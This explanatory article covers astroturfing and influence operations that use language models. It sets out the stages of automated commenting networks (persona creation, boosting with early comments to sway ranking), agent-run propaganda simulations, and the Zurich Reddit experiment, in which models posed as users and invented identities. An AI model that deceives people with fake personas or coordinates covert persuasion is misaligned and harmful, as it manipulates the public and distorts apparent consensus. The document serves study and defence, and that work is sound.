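# Automated persuasion and astroturfing by language models on social platforms

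## What is astroturfing, and what do language models change about it?

Astroturfing is organised activity made to look like the independent support of many ordinary people. For example, a company might pay for product reviews under invented names, or a government office might have its staff praise official policy from accounts that look private. This creates apparent consensus, in which many independent people seem to hold a view, whether or not they do. Until recently, somebody had to write each comment or paste the same one repeatedly. Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write in response to instructions. They can produce any number of different comments, and people, companies and states now use them to do this on social platforms.

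The word "astroturfing" is a pun on "grassroots". *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier et al., 2026) traces it to 1985, when US senator Lloyd Bentsen received many letters opposing his plan to raise taxes on alcohol. Bentsen reportedly replied that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf, a brand of synthetic grass, and that this was "generated mail". The story may not be true. It is also unclear who produced the letters. The alcohol lobby might have written and mailed them all, or it might have drafted letters that real citizens then signed. Disputes about online campaigns today involve the same ambiguity.

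### Hidden coordination and pretended independence

Scholars use the word "astroturfing" loosely. Alloing and colleagues found 2,120 articles that mention it, only 41 of them devoted to the subject, and no stable agreement on its boundaries. For online campaigns, the most useful definition is from *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022), which describes astroturfing as a centrally coordinated campaign whose participants pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently. The definition requires both hidden coordination (somebody secretly directs the activity) and pretended independence (participants appear to have decided to speak up on their own). Schoch and colleagues had politics in mind, but their definition fits fake product reviews just as well.

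Astroturfing deceives people about who is speaking and why. It doesn't require automation. In 2014 the Canadian telecommunications company Bell encouraged its own employees to write reviews supporting its new apps in Apple's and Google's app stores, and later paid a fine for it. The content doesn't have to be false either. A campaign of patriotic slogans contains little that anyone could check, and Schoch and colleagues note that astroturfing accounts may or may not spread false news.

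Most online astroturfing uses inauthentic accounts, which misrepresent who runs them, whether a person or a program does the posting. An account's persona is the invented identity it presents, including its name, photo, job and history. An influence operation is a covert, organised attempt to shape public opinion or a political outcome, and influence-for-hire firms sell such operations to clients. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses the term coordinated inauthentic behavior for networks of accounts that work together to mislead others about who is behind them.

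Spam overlaps with astroturfing only when the bulk messages are fake endorsements. A spammer who wants clicks can send a million identical advertisements without making them look like the views of a million people. Open advocacy also differs from astroturfing, because its coordination is visible. When a campaign group puts a form letter on its website and supporters add their names, an official who receives ten thousand copies can see that they share a source. Someone who asks a language model to fix the grammar of a comment, or to word an opinion better, isn't astroturfing either, since nobody directs them and the opinion is their own. Counting machine-written comments therefore doesn't show how many are astroturfed.

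### Hard cases

Suppose a campaign runs an invented nurse alongside forty other personas, and the nurse posts a correct figure about hospital waiting times. This is astroturfing even though the figure is correct. Alloing and colleagues likewise count it as astroturfing when a group poses as an individual to post a genuine message, but not when a politician posts disinformation under their own name. The reason, according to *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026), is that coordinated accounts can distort how popular a claim seems without altering the claim.

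A lone writer using a pseudonym is a different case. Malkamäki and colleagues accept that concealment can be necessary and legitimate, for instance under a totalitarian regime, and see misrepresentation only where the anonymous person pretends to be somebody they are not. A lone writer who invents the nurse has made an inauthentic account, but it is hard to call this astroturfing without organised activity or an attempt to look like many people.

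A bot whose label identifies it as a program and names its operator meets neither part of the definition. Malkamäki and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They hold that disclosed activity, such as parody or openly partisan advocacy, may still misrepresent things but usually does not count as strategic deception. With a label that reads only "automated account", the bot no longer poses as a citizen, but its sponsor stays hidden. Labelled bots could also add to a post's engagement (the likes, replies, shares and follows that platforms count and use to rank posts), and people who then see the post higher in their feeds may never see the label.

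The most awkward case is a campaign in which every participant is a real person, which Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) call cyborg propaganda in *Puppets or partners?*. An organiser enters a directive, such as "Oppose the new tax bill", into an app. A language model uses each participant's posting history and background to write a separate version in that person's voice. The participant approves the text with a tap or two and posts it from their own account. Software then tracks the reactions, and the organiser adjusts the next directive. Such systems are on the market. Kunst and colleagues cite investigative reporting on LogiVote, a platform that generates comments for users to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

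Kunst and colleagues distinguish cyborg propaganda from traditional astroturfing, which lacked its scale. Cyborg propaganda still meets the two-part definition of astroturfing if the audience cannot see the organiser, because the coordination is then hidden and each post passes for the poster's own unprompted thought. Good Authority's *Millions of fake commenters asked the FCC to end net neutrality* also treats it as astroturfing to recruit people who pose as unprompted supporters, so astroturfing does not require inauthentic accounts.

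Kunst and colleagues set out a serious defence of the practice. Paid advertising and influencers already drown out ordinary users, who might pool their attention as a union pools labour, and people who hold an opinion but write badly would get help expressing it. They think this defence works only under four conditions: poor groups have the tools on the same terms as rich ones, participants can see who funds and directs the campaign, participants can change the text substantially, and the operator is publicly identifiable. They judge that the commercial systems meet none of these. A tool that met all four would be much like a better-written form letter. Only the last condition bears directly on whether a campaign is astroturfing; the others concern its fairness to participants and rivals.

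### Wages, templates and 18 million fake comments

Before language models, large campaigns mostly relied on paid or directed writers. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) used leaked emails from one district's propaganda office to identify 43,757 posts written at the government's direction as if by ordinary citizens. From these, they estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year across China. The writers are popularly called the "50-cent party" after a rumour about their pay per post, which the study found to be incorrect. The study also found that they mostly cheered for the country and its history, apparently to change the subject, rather than arguing with critics as was commonly believed. Cheerleading is also practical because the writer needs to know very little about the thread.

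Staff at Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, had the harder task of posing as foreigners in other countries' arguments. One former employee told Time that he earned 45,000 rubles a month, then about $700. Staff in the "American department" got about $1,300 to $2,000, according to International Business Times' *Russian troll farm employee*, probably largely because they needed good English. In Meduza's *An ex St. Petersburg troll speaks out* (2017), another former employee described training in American disputes over taxes, guns and LGBT rights. Staff followed tens of thousands of comments on US news sites to learn what people there talked about, and management fined them for primitive posts. The US Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies* alleges that the operation employed hundreds of people and had an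 annual budget of millions of dollars.

The fines reflect a problem that money only partly solves. Hired writers do not share their employer's goals, so when unsupervised they reuse text, build thin personas and stop at closing time. Schoch and colleagues looked for these habits in the campaigns that Twitter disclosed up to early 2021. The accounts were busiest in office hours and went quiet on the target country's days off. On average, 74% of the accounts in a campaign had posted or reposted the same message as another account within a short time, which regular users almost never did.

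Copying by software was cheaper still, and more conspicuous. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, asked the public about repealing net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all data alike. More than 22 million comments came in. Nearly 18 million of them were fake, the New York Attorney General's office found after an investigation reported by Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*. Both sides had cheated:

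| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position on net neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | more than 8.5 million | against |
| One 19-year-old college student, using software | more than 7.7 million | for |
| Unidentified | more than 1.6 million | for |

The industry group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents a comment. Its money went to lead generators, firms that collect consumers' contact details for marketing. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that these firms were supposed to solicit real comments with prizes such as gift cards, but instead fabricated them under the names of real people who had not consented. One firm took its names from a data breach. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud". Internal documents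 show that the campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

The text of the comments looked suspicious. In *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality*, published while the matter was still open, Pew Research Center found that only 6% of the comments were unique and that 475,482 of them arrived in the same second on 19 July. Pew added that repetition alone proves little, because there is nothing wrong with filing in bulk. The most common comment, for example, with 2.8 million copies, matched a form on a public campaign website.

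A batch from 24 May held 86,237 comments, all filed in one second, and no two were identical. An earlier policy had "functioned supremely well for decades" in one comment and "functioned fabulously smoothly for decades" in another. Somebody had apparently used software to swap synonyms, which avoided exact duplicates but kept the same sentence structure throughout.

### What a language model removes, and what it leaves

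In 2017, an organiser could pay people to write distinct comments or use templates that gave the campaign away. Kunst and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between scale and stealth, which language models largely remove. Once the system exists, the researchers argue, each further comment costs almost nothing, however different it is from the last. Their argument is conceptual and does not measure the price per comment, but it is hard to doubt that generating comments costs less than paying writers a monthly wage.

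With language models, fluent writing is also no longer scarce. The same model can write in English or Portuguese, as an academic or as an annoyed commuter, so an operation no longer has to pay extra for an "American department". Kunst and colleagues cite contrary evidence on how closely models can imitate a particular person's style, but a campaign with invented personas doesn't need to imitate anyone in particular.

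Language models change replies more than any other part of astroturfing. Older automated accounts often handled replies poorly, whereas a language model can take the whole thread as input and respond to the last point in it. A model connected to software tools so that it can carry out a series of actions without a prompt for each one is called an AI agent, and it can find the thread and post the reply itself. If the organiser uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the model's maker cannot monitor or stop that use.

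Even when a language model writes the comments, a campaign still has to get them posted, seen and believed. Every comment needs an account to post it. Cyborg propaganda uses the accounts of willing people, and Kunst and colleagues call recruiting them the bottleneck. To get around it, some campaigns may push participants to report the political leanings of friends and neighbours. Networks of fake accounts often end up talking mainly to one another, and better writing does not fix that. People also trust those they know, which helps explain why a campaign would recruit real participants instead of inventing personas. Some of the old signs of coordination may also survive, because simultaneous bursts of activity come partly from central instructions and varying the wording does not remove them.

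### Spread, and three separate questions

Investigators who uncover an operation need some way to say how serious it is. In 2020 Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed sorting operations by how far their content spreads beyond their own accounts, using only evidence that outsiders can observe:

- **Category One:** the content stays in one community on one platform.
- **Category Two:** it reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms.
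- **Category Three:** it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- **Category Four:** mainstream media amplify it.
- **Category Five:** celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
- **Category Six:** it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

Analysts can use the Breakout Scale "without having to measure changes in behavior", as Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* puts it. That makes the scale convenient, but while a high category generally shows that content spread, it doesn't show whether the content changed anyone's mind. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) adds that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral and works less well for others. For example, forged emails to a single regulator may never appear on a social platform.

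Capability, use and effect are therefore separate questions. Capability is what language models can do, which experiments can test. Use is what people have deployed, which investigators establish from leaks, platform data and confessions. It includes prevalence, the share of comments or accounts in a given place that are of a given kind. Effect is what changed as a result. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) sets the standard for effect as a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the operation, and treats platform metrics as intermediate measures at best.

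In June 2025, air-quality regulators in California voted down rules to phase down gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments through a company named CiviClick. Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* (2026), reports that CiviClick sells AI tools for personalising messages. Its chief executive denies using them in this campaign. The agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and three of the five who replied knew nothing of the comments. Five replies were too few for the agency to judge the whole batch. The consultant who hired CiviClick said in a sponsored article about his own campaign that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but nobody knows how the board would have voted without the comments.

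## How does an automated commenting operation work?

In 2026 Meta removed a network of accounts, run from Israel, that commented on its own posts. The network included 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Facebook Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts, according to Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). Some posed as local news sources, religious organisations, activists or civic groups. Others were automated and used AI to write comments on the first group's posts, so that more people would see those posts. The operators called the method "Mother-Child", presumably with the main accounts as mothers and the commenting accounts as children.

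Meta thinks the network was an influence-for-hire business with several clients, which would explain its mixture of causes. Before France's 2026 municipal elections, it attacked candidates and spread stories about the "Islamization" of France. It used the same method to push partisan content in Togo and Gabon, anti-government messages in Iran and Angola, and anti-immigrant messages in Britain and Australia. The operators spent about $100 on advertising, and around 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, though some of those followers may be fake.

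An operation like this has seven stages. Someone obtains an account, gives it a persona, picks a post to answer, produces the text and posts it. Other accounts may then boost the comment or the post it answers, and someone reports the results to a manager or client. Meta doesn't explain where the Mother-Child accounts came from or what the clients were told about them, but other operations show how those stages can work.

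### Three degrees of automation

In the simplest arrangement, a person asks a chatbot for comments and pastes them into a social platform. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who worked largely like this. One group often specified how many comments it wanted, a short length and a colloquial tone. The comments then appeared on X under accounts that were probably inauthentic. In this arrangement, the model only writes the comments, and a person still chooses the topic, the account and when to post.

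In more automated operations, a program uses a model to write each comment. The program detects a new post, sends the text to the model through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another), gets a comment back and posts it. People choose the targets and write the instructions once, and the program can then repeat the cycle thousands of times. The Mother-Child network worked this way. Meta says the network connected to one AI company's API to automate its commenting.

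In the most automated operations, AI agents run the accounts. The operator gives each agent a goal and access to an account. The agent then decides what to read, whether to reply, like or follow, and what to try next based on the response. An ordinary commenting program instead follows a fixed routine and uses the model only to write the comments.

Meta wrote in August 2026 that it had not yet seen hostile groups use agents at scale, though reports of agent-run accounts followed in September. In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) had similarly concluded in April that most commenting systems from Chinese firms still depended on human operators who managed the work with digital tools, and that the fully autonomous systems seemed to be largely in testing.

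Real operations don't always fit one degree of automation. The people pasting comments from ChatGPT also asked it for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, so they were apparently trying to automate more of the work. "AI-powered" in a headline can mean any of the three degrees.

### Accounts and personas

Language models help least with obtaining accounts, which is mostly bulk registration and trade that ordinary software and hired people can handle. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that somebody had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to stockpile them. Meta treats them as a fraud problem and does not link them to any influence operation, but they suggest how large the supply of accounts is. A separate network, run from France and Spain and probably working for Russians, used some profiles that appear to have come from account farms. Operators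 also plan around platform enforcement at this stage and every later one.

AI has a larger role in creating personas. An image model can supply the face, and a language model can write the biography and the older posts that make an account look established. In one Russian network, Meta found what it calls "full-stack synthetic personas", with photos and videos of the same invented people, written biographies and research articles. The personas belonged to a fabricated think tank, the "International Burke Institute". After about $6,400 of advertising, its Facebook Pages had roughly 200 followers and its Instagram accounts had about the same number.

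The commenting accounts in the Mother-Child network were much cruder, yet the network had far more followers. The two operations differed in too many ways for a fair comparison, but a detailed persona clearly doesn't guarantee an audience. An account that only comments may not need one, since few readers will open its profile, but an account that has to win its own followers needs a more detailed one. Meta reproduces one such persona, "Ani, 25", which a Russian operation used to target Armenians living in Germany. She supposedly divides her time between Berlin and Yerevan and promises honest opinions about Armenia.

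People generally still choose the personas. The operators in OpenAI's report posed as immigrants, students, mothers, clerks and investors, depending on whom they wanted to reach.

### Choosing a post and writing the comment

Choosing which posts to answer is easy in a Mother-Child network because the targets are the network's own posts. A program needs only a list of the main accounts and a way to detect their new posts, so it doesn't need a model to assess whether each post is relevant.

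Joining other people's conversations takes more work. Meta found that the Israeli operators had also aimed a small cluster of bots at the New York mayoral campaign, where they posted in local Facebook groups and left comments. To find posts, software can search for keywords or watch particular accounts, and then a person or a model has to choose which ones to answer. A language model can do this because it can classify a post by subject and by the side it takes. The ChatGPT users in OpenAI's report also used it for clerical work. They had it extract usernames, attach X or YouTube links to them and format the results for worksheets, though OpenAI doesn't say what the lists were for.

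To write a comment, a model needs the post and an instruction about what to argue. It may also get the earlier replies and a description of the persona. Meta describes the Mother-Child comments as "contextually relevant", so the model presumably received at least the post's text or a summary of it.

OpenAI's report describes a group that asked ChatGPT for comments arguing that data centres raise ordinary families' electricity bills. The group based its requests on a real regional newspaper's reporting about electricity auctions, and the X accounts posted the results next to links to genuine news stories. The operators supplied the argument and evidence, and ChatGPT supplied the wording. ChatGPT refused the same group's requests for inflammatory or personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li.

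### Posting, boosting and ranking

Posting doesn't require a language model, because a person can paste the comment or a program can submit it on a schedule. Likes and reposts need no text, so simple scripts can also handle much of the boosting.

In the Mother-Child network, a comment was mainly meant to make the post above it more prominent, and it could do that even if nobody found it convincing. Asking only whether such comments persuade readers therefore misses much of their purpose.

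Comments can move a post higher in users' feeds. A platform has far more posts than any user will look at, so its software estimates which ones each user is likely to respond to and shows those first. It bases this estimate partly on the engagement a post has already received. A new post has little history, so a few early responses can change the estimate a lot.

Suppose a platform shows two new posts to 200 accounts each, and two real people comment on each post. If 30 of the accounts shown the first post are fake and also comment, that post has 32 comments (a rate of 16%), while the second has 2 (1%). A ranking system that counted the fake comments as real would show the first post to more people, and genuine responses from some of them would then count in its favour too. The same 30 comments would make almost no difference to a post that a million people had already seen. Early comments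 also affect people directly, since a busy thread can look more worth reading and make a view seem widely shared.

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of similar tactics in earlier campaigns, where accounts posted in sync or re-shared one another's messages, both to suggest a consensus and to make recommendation systems treat the content as popular. It is unclear how well this works, because real ranking systems use many signals besides comments and can discount accounts that look suspicious. Meta says the Mother-Child comments were meant to increase reach, but gives no figure for how much they increased it.

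### Reporting to a manager or client

People who run these operations have to show somebody that they did the work. Software can count the posts, likes and followers, and a language model can turn the counts into a report. The users whom OpenAI banned from ChatGPT had used it to draft and polish their work reports. One report about Facebook described building trustworthy everyday personas, having accounts interact to amplify a message, and testing different topics, formats and audiences. OpenAI thinks that one of the two groups involved was a social media team at a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients.

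Some commercial software for commenting operations mainly helps manage staff. Ohlberg describes a Chinese product called "Army Dog", which lets administrators assign tasks, hand out talking points, coordinate when and where comments appear, and track what the commenters do. A rival system mainly monitors staff, simplifies their tasks and evaluates their performance.

Such reports can make a weak operation look busy, because a manager who saw only the number of comments posted would not know whether anyone responded to them. OpenAI found that most of the posts it traced got little or no engagement, and it placed the second group, which wrote about tariffs and technology, in Category One of the Breakout Scale. The Mother-Child method makes the problem worse, because the commenting accounts increase the engagement figures that a client might use to judge the main accounts. Meta doesn't say whether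 the clients knew how much of the engagement was fake.

### The Russian bot farm of 2024

Operations before the Mother-Child network also divided their accounts into those that carried a message and those that boosted it. In July 2024 the US Justice Department (2024) announced that it had searched 968 accounts on X and seized two internet domains belonging to a Russian bot farm. According to the department, the state broadcaster RT developed the bot farm and Russia's Federal Security Service operated it. Many of the accounts purportedly belonged to Americans.

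RT had access to software called Meliorator as early as 2022. *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), issued by the FBI with US, Canadian and Dutch partners, explains how it worked. Operators used a control panel with one tab for "souls", meaning personas, and another for "thoughts", meaning actions for a persona or group of personas to carry out. An operator could choose some of a soul's characteristics, such as its politics or location, and the software generated the rest. A thought might be to like, repost or comment on a post.

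Meliorator produced three types of account:

- accounts with a full profile, including an AI-generated photo, which did most of the posting;
- nearly empty accounts, which mainly liked what others had shared;
- accounts built from collected data to look especially authentic, which gathered followers and repeated disinformation from other accounts.

In the operation the FBI described, AI mostly helped create profiles, while the accounts followed prepared scenarios. The software could answer direct messages but generally did not, to limit the need to respond in real time.

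NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, reported that, as of early 2024, AI-generated comments on X and Facebook were simulating political discussions on sensitive topics.

### What GoLaxy planned

GoLaxy is a data company in Beijing. A research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 2010, according to Defense One (2025), and there is no public confirmation that the government controls it directly. In 2025, Vanderbilt University researchers Goldstein and Benson published 399 pages of leaked files from the company in *The GoLaxy Documents*. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that GoLaxy denied everything when the New York Times asked about the files.

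In one file, the script of a pitch to leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the GoLaxy team describes a system named GoPro that would cover most of the stages above. It would monitor political events, identify people to target, help write content and distribute it. The writing tool could reword one draft into several versions with the same meaning. The team claimed to have several hundred humanlike bot accounts on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, with a single control panel to post, comment and repost in batches. It also claimed that government departments were already using parts of the system.

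The same script describes all this as only the first step of a long march and includes a request to the Academy's leaders for more support. It also describes Hong Kong's 2020 national security law as recent, so the pitch probably predates ChatGPT, and its writing tools were probably much weaker than today's models.

A set of planning slides describes a more modest operation. The team would focus on Hong Kong's legislative election, build up some accounts on four platforms and leave "rational" comments beneath accounts it considered anti-China, hoping to divide that group. The comments would come from a mix of manual work and algorithms, and the slides recommend using or adapting existing technology where possible.

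The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises an analysis of other files by Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei. The lab found a more ambitious plan, with at least 100 virtual personas that could converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English. It also found an admission that building many convincing accounts remained a bottleneck.

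In an essay carried by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson wrote that GoLaxy "is already undertaking such operations". The accounts that outsiders have found don't show much of an operation, however. Doublethink Lab could confidently attribute four accounts to GoLaxy, partly because company engineers followed or befriended two of them. Ohlberg adds that the accounts in the files were at an early stage and did not yet appear to be running sophisticated campaigns. GoLaxy may have other accounts that nobody has found. The company wrote the pitch to win support, so it is better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build than of what it had built.

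### Agents that coordinate in a simulation

Orlando and colleagues used a simulated platform modelled on X to test whether people would still need to organise the accounts if AI agents ran them. Their study drew attention in March 2026, when the University of Southern California publicised it in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026).

The simulation had 50 agents, all running on the same open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaign agents, instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Half of these leaned towards the campaign's views and half against them. In each of 50 rounds, the agents received a feed of posts and could write, comment, re-share or follow.

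The researchers compared three conditions. In one, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the last, they also held a strategy session every five rounds, where they reviewed their results and made proposals, and a separate agent combined these into a plan. The researchers ran each condition three times and measured both how closely the campaign agents coordinated and how the ordinary agents responded:

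| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Strategy sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of campaign agents' posts (maximum 1) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what campaign agents re-shared (maximum 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

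The campaign agents coordinated nearly as closely when they only knew who their teammates were as when they held strategy sessions. They re-shared one another's posts and repeated messages that had already done well. Even agents that knew only the goal mostly re-shared teammates' posts. When the campaign was more organised, ordinary agents re-shared more of its posts, but they did not comment more, and the campaign did not reach a more varied audience. Ballon reports that the researchers later found consistent results with 500 agents.

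The claim that knowing one's teammates is enough for coordination is questionable, because some of the extra coordination may have come from agents following instructions in the prompt. According to the paper's main text, nobody gave the agents explicit guidelines for coordinating, but according to its appendix, the prompt that named the teammates also added "explicit instructions for coordination".

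Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, told Ballon that this kind of autonomous coordination is "already technically possible". The experiment supports that claim for agents interacting among themselves. It can't show how people would respond, because the ordinary users were copies of the same model, and a model may find its own writing style unusually appealing or easy to imitate. The researchers also did not model moderators who might remove the campaign's accounts. The study doesn't test the method behind the Mother-Child network either. Half of each agent's feed came from accounts it followed and the other half from a random sample of the rest, so a burst of early comments could not make a post more likely to appear in strangers' feeds.

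## What did the secret Reddit experiment show?

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich used language models to argue with people on Reddit and try to change their minds, through accounts that posed as ordinary users. The team never published a full paper, but its anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that the models' comments succeeded three to six times as often as human ones. The experiment is good evidence that model-written comments can persuade strangers who have asked for counterarguments, but much weaker evidence that the models argued better than people.

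The experiment took place on r/changemyview, a forum that has about 3.8 million members. A user posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it, and every direct reply must challenge some part of it. If a comment convinces the poster to reconsider or modify the view, the poster awards it a "delta", after the mathematical symbol for change. Researchers can therefore treat a delta as a public sign that an argument worked on the person it addressed.

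### From a new post to a reply

A program handled most of the work. It first used a model with web search to screen new posts, and it dropped any that required knowledge of events after December 2023, which the models might lack. It then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balanced by topic and reading difficulty:

- **Generic:** the models received only the post's title and text.
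- **Personalised:** the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community-aligned:** the replies came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had won deltas in the past, so that it would pick up the forum's style and unwritten norms.

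GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all released in 2024, wrote the generic and personalised replies. For every post, the program generated 16 candidate replies, and a model judged them in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay, usually of about 15 minutes. The researchers say that one of them reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful or unethical.

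Sources report different counts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. The research team's abstract, written while the experiment was still running, covers 1,061 posts. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) put the number of accounts at 34, but the archive they studied, which Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release, holds 1,532 comments from 33 accounts.

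### Deltas in each condition

The researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. They then compared how often the experiment's comments and human users' direct replies won a delta. They also ranked each condition against individual users who had written at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment. "Experts" were the users in that group who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

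| Condition | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% | – | – |

The accounts also earned more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation based on other users' votes. That averages roughly six to nine points per comment, depending on which count of comments is used, but a few popular comments could account for much of the total.

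Personalised comments did barely better than generic ones, at 18.0% against 16.8%. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had about 160 posts, and the gap is about two deltas. The simplest explanation is that the post contained most of what the models needed. Someone who explains at length why physics teachers should earn more than English teachers has shown which reasons matter to them, and their age and location may add little. If so, an operation could skip the profiling, the more intrusive part of the work, and be almost as persuasive.

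However, the sample is too small to show whether personalisation helped. The data are compatible with it raising the delta rate by about nine percentage points or lowering it by about seven. The guessed traits may also have been wrong, or too broad to be useful. The result therefore counts against a large benefit from this kind of profiling, but a more detailed profile might work better.

The community-aligned model did worst, which is more surprising because it was trained on comments that had won deltas. But this condition used a single model, while the others drew on three, so imitating successful comments may not explain the poor result.

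### Were the models better than people?

Random assignment makes the comparison between the three conditions fairly sound. The comparison with the human baseline is less reliable because people chose which posts to answer, and many of them presumably wrote a quick line or two. The models' comments had a median length of 226 words, according to Jaidka and Ahmed, and each was selected from 16 drafts. They were also posted early, though the researchers say the results held after accounting for timing.

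The baseline calculation may also have favoured the models. Suppose one post gets 5 human replies and another gets 95, and each poster awards one delta. People have then won 2 deltas with 100 replies, a rate of 2%. If a program leaves one reply on each post, each as good as the average human reply there, it has a 20% chance of a delta on the quiet post and about a 1% chance on the busy one, an average of more than 10%. The program looks about five times as persuasive as people, although its replies are no better. The researchers could have avoided this by comparing each model-written reply with the human replies to the same post, but the abstract reports no such comparison. The percentile ranks have a similar weakness, because individual users also chose which threads to join.

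Another problem is that the analysis excluded deleted posts, which made up more than half of the total, and it's unclear from the abstract whether the human baseline excluded them too. If every deleted post counted as a failure, the models' delta rates would fall by more than half. The overall totals of 137 deltas and 1,783 comments give a rate of about 8%, still well above the human baseline of 2.7%, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of comment.

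The researchers wrote that their percentile ranks were approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risks from AI. Their data can't support that claim, but they may have been right that models can out-argue people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later preregistered experiments in which newer systems beat even world championship debaters.

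### What a delta measures

A delta can mark a small concession. The abstract reproduces a human discussion about paying teachers more if their subjects are in demand. The poster gave one delta with thanks for pointing out factors they had ignored, and another to someone who suggested paying all teachers more. Neither delta meant the poster had switched sides. The abstract reports no follow-up, so nobody knows whether the posters who awarded deltas to the models still held their new views a week later.

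Posters on r/changemyview are also unusually open to persuasion. They come to hear the other side, and the forum treats changing one's mind as an achievement. A covert campaign in a local Facebook group would mostly reach people who had not asked to have their views challenged. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that a chatbot that covertly argued against its users' opinions shifted those opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, though in private conversations rather than on a forum.

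The experiment also left out much of what distinguishes astroturfing. The archive has almost as many threads as comments, so the accounts rarely appeared in the same thread. They had a hidden organiser and pretended to be independent, but they argued against whatever the poster believed and did not try to make one view look popular. The results therefore concern how persuasive a single comment is, and they can't show what happens when thirty accounts agree with one another. The researchers did not measure the effect on people who read the threads without posting.

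### Invented lives

Many of the comments relied on invented personal experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and another that criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man". A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder found an account that claimed to be a former surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy.

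Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the archived comments and found that about 43% claimed a social, professional or personal identity. About 65% appealed to first-hand experience, and 75% cited outside sources such as laws or research. Earlier studies of human comments on the forum found that most made no claim to authority.

These inventions make the delta rates harder to interpret. A poster who changed their mind because of what an invented shelter worker described was responding to false evidence that an honest human commenter could not have offered. A fairer test would have compared the models with people who were equally free to lie. The Decoder suggests that the invented identities belonged to the personalised condition, but the public archive does not show which condition or model produced each comment. Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether comments with invented identities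 won more deltas.

Outsiders are unlikely to be able to check these results. The researchers decided not to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The delta rates for each condition therefore come only from a preliminary summary.

### Why nobody objected at the time

The researchers report that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. This fits with the karma and deltas the comments received. It also shows that an account could take part in the forum for months without readers openly challenging it, which is most of what a covert operation needs from its text.

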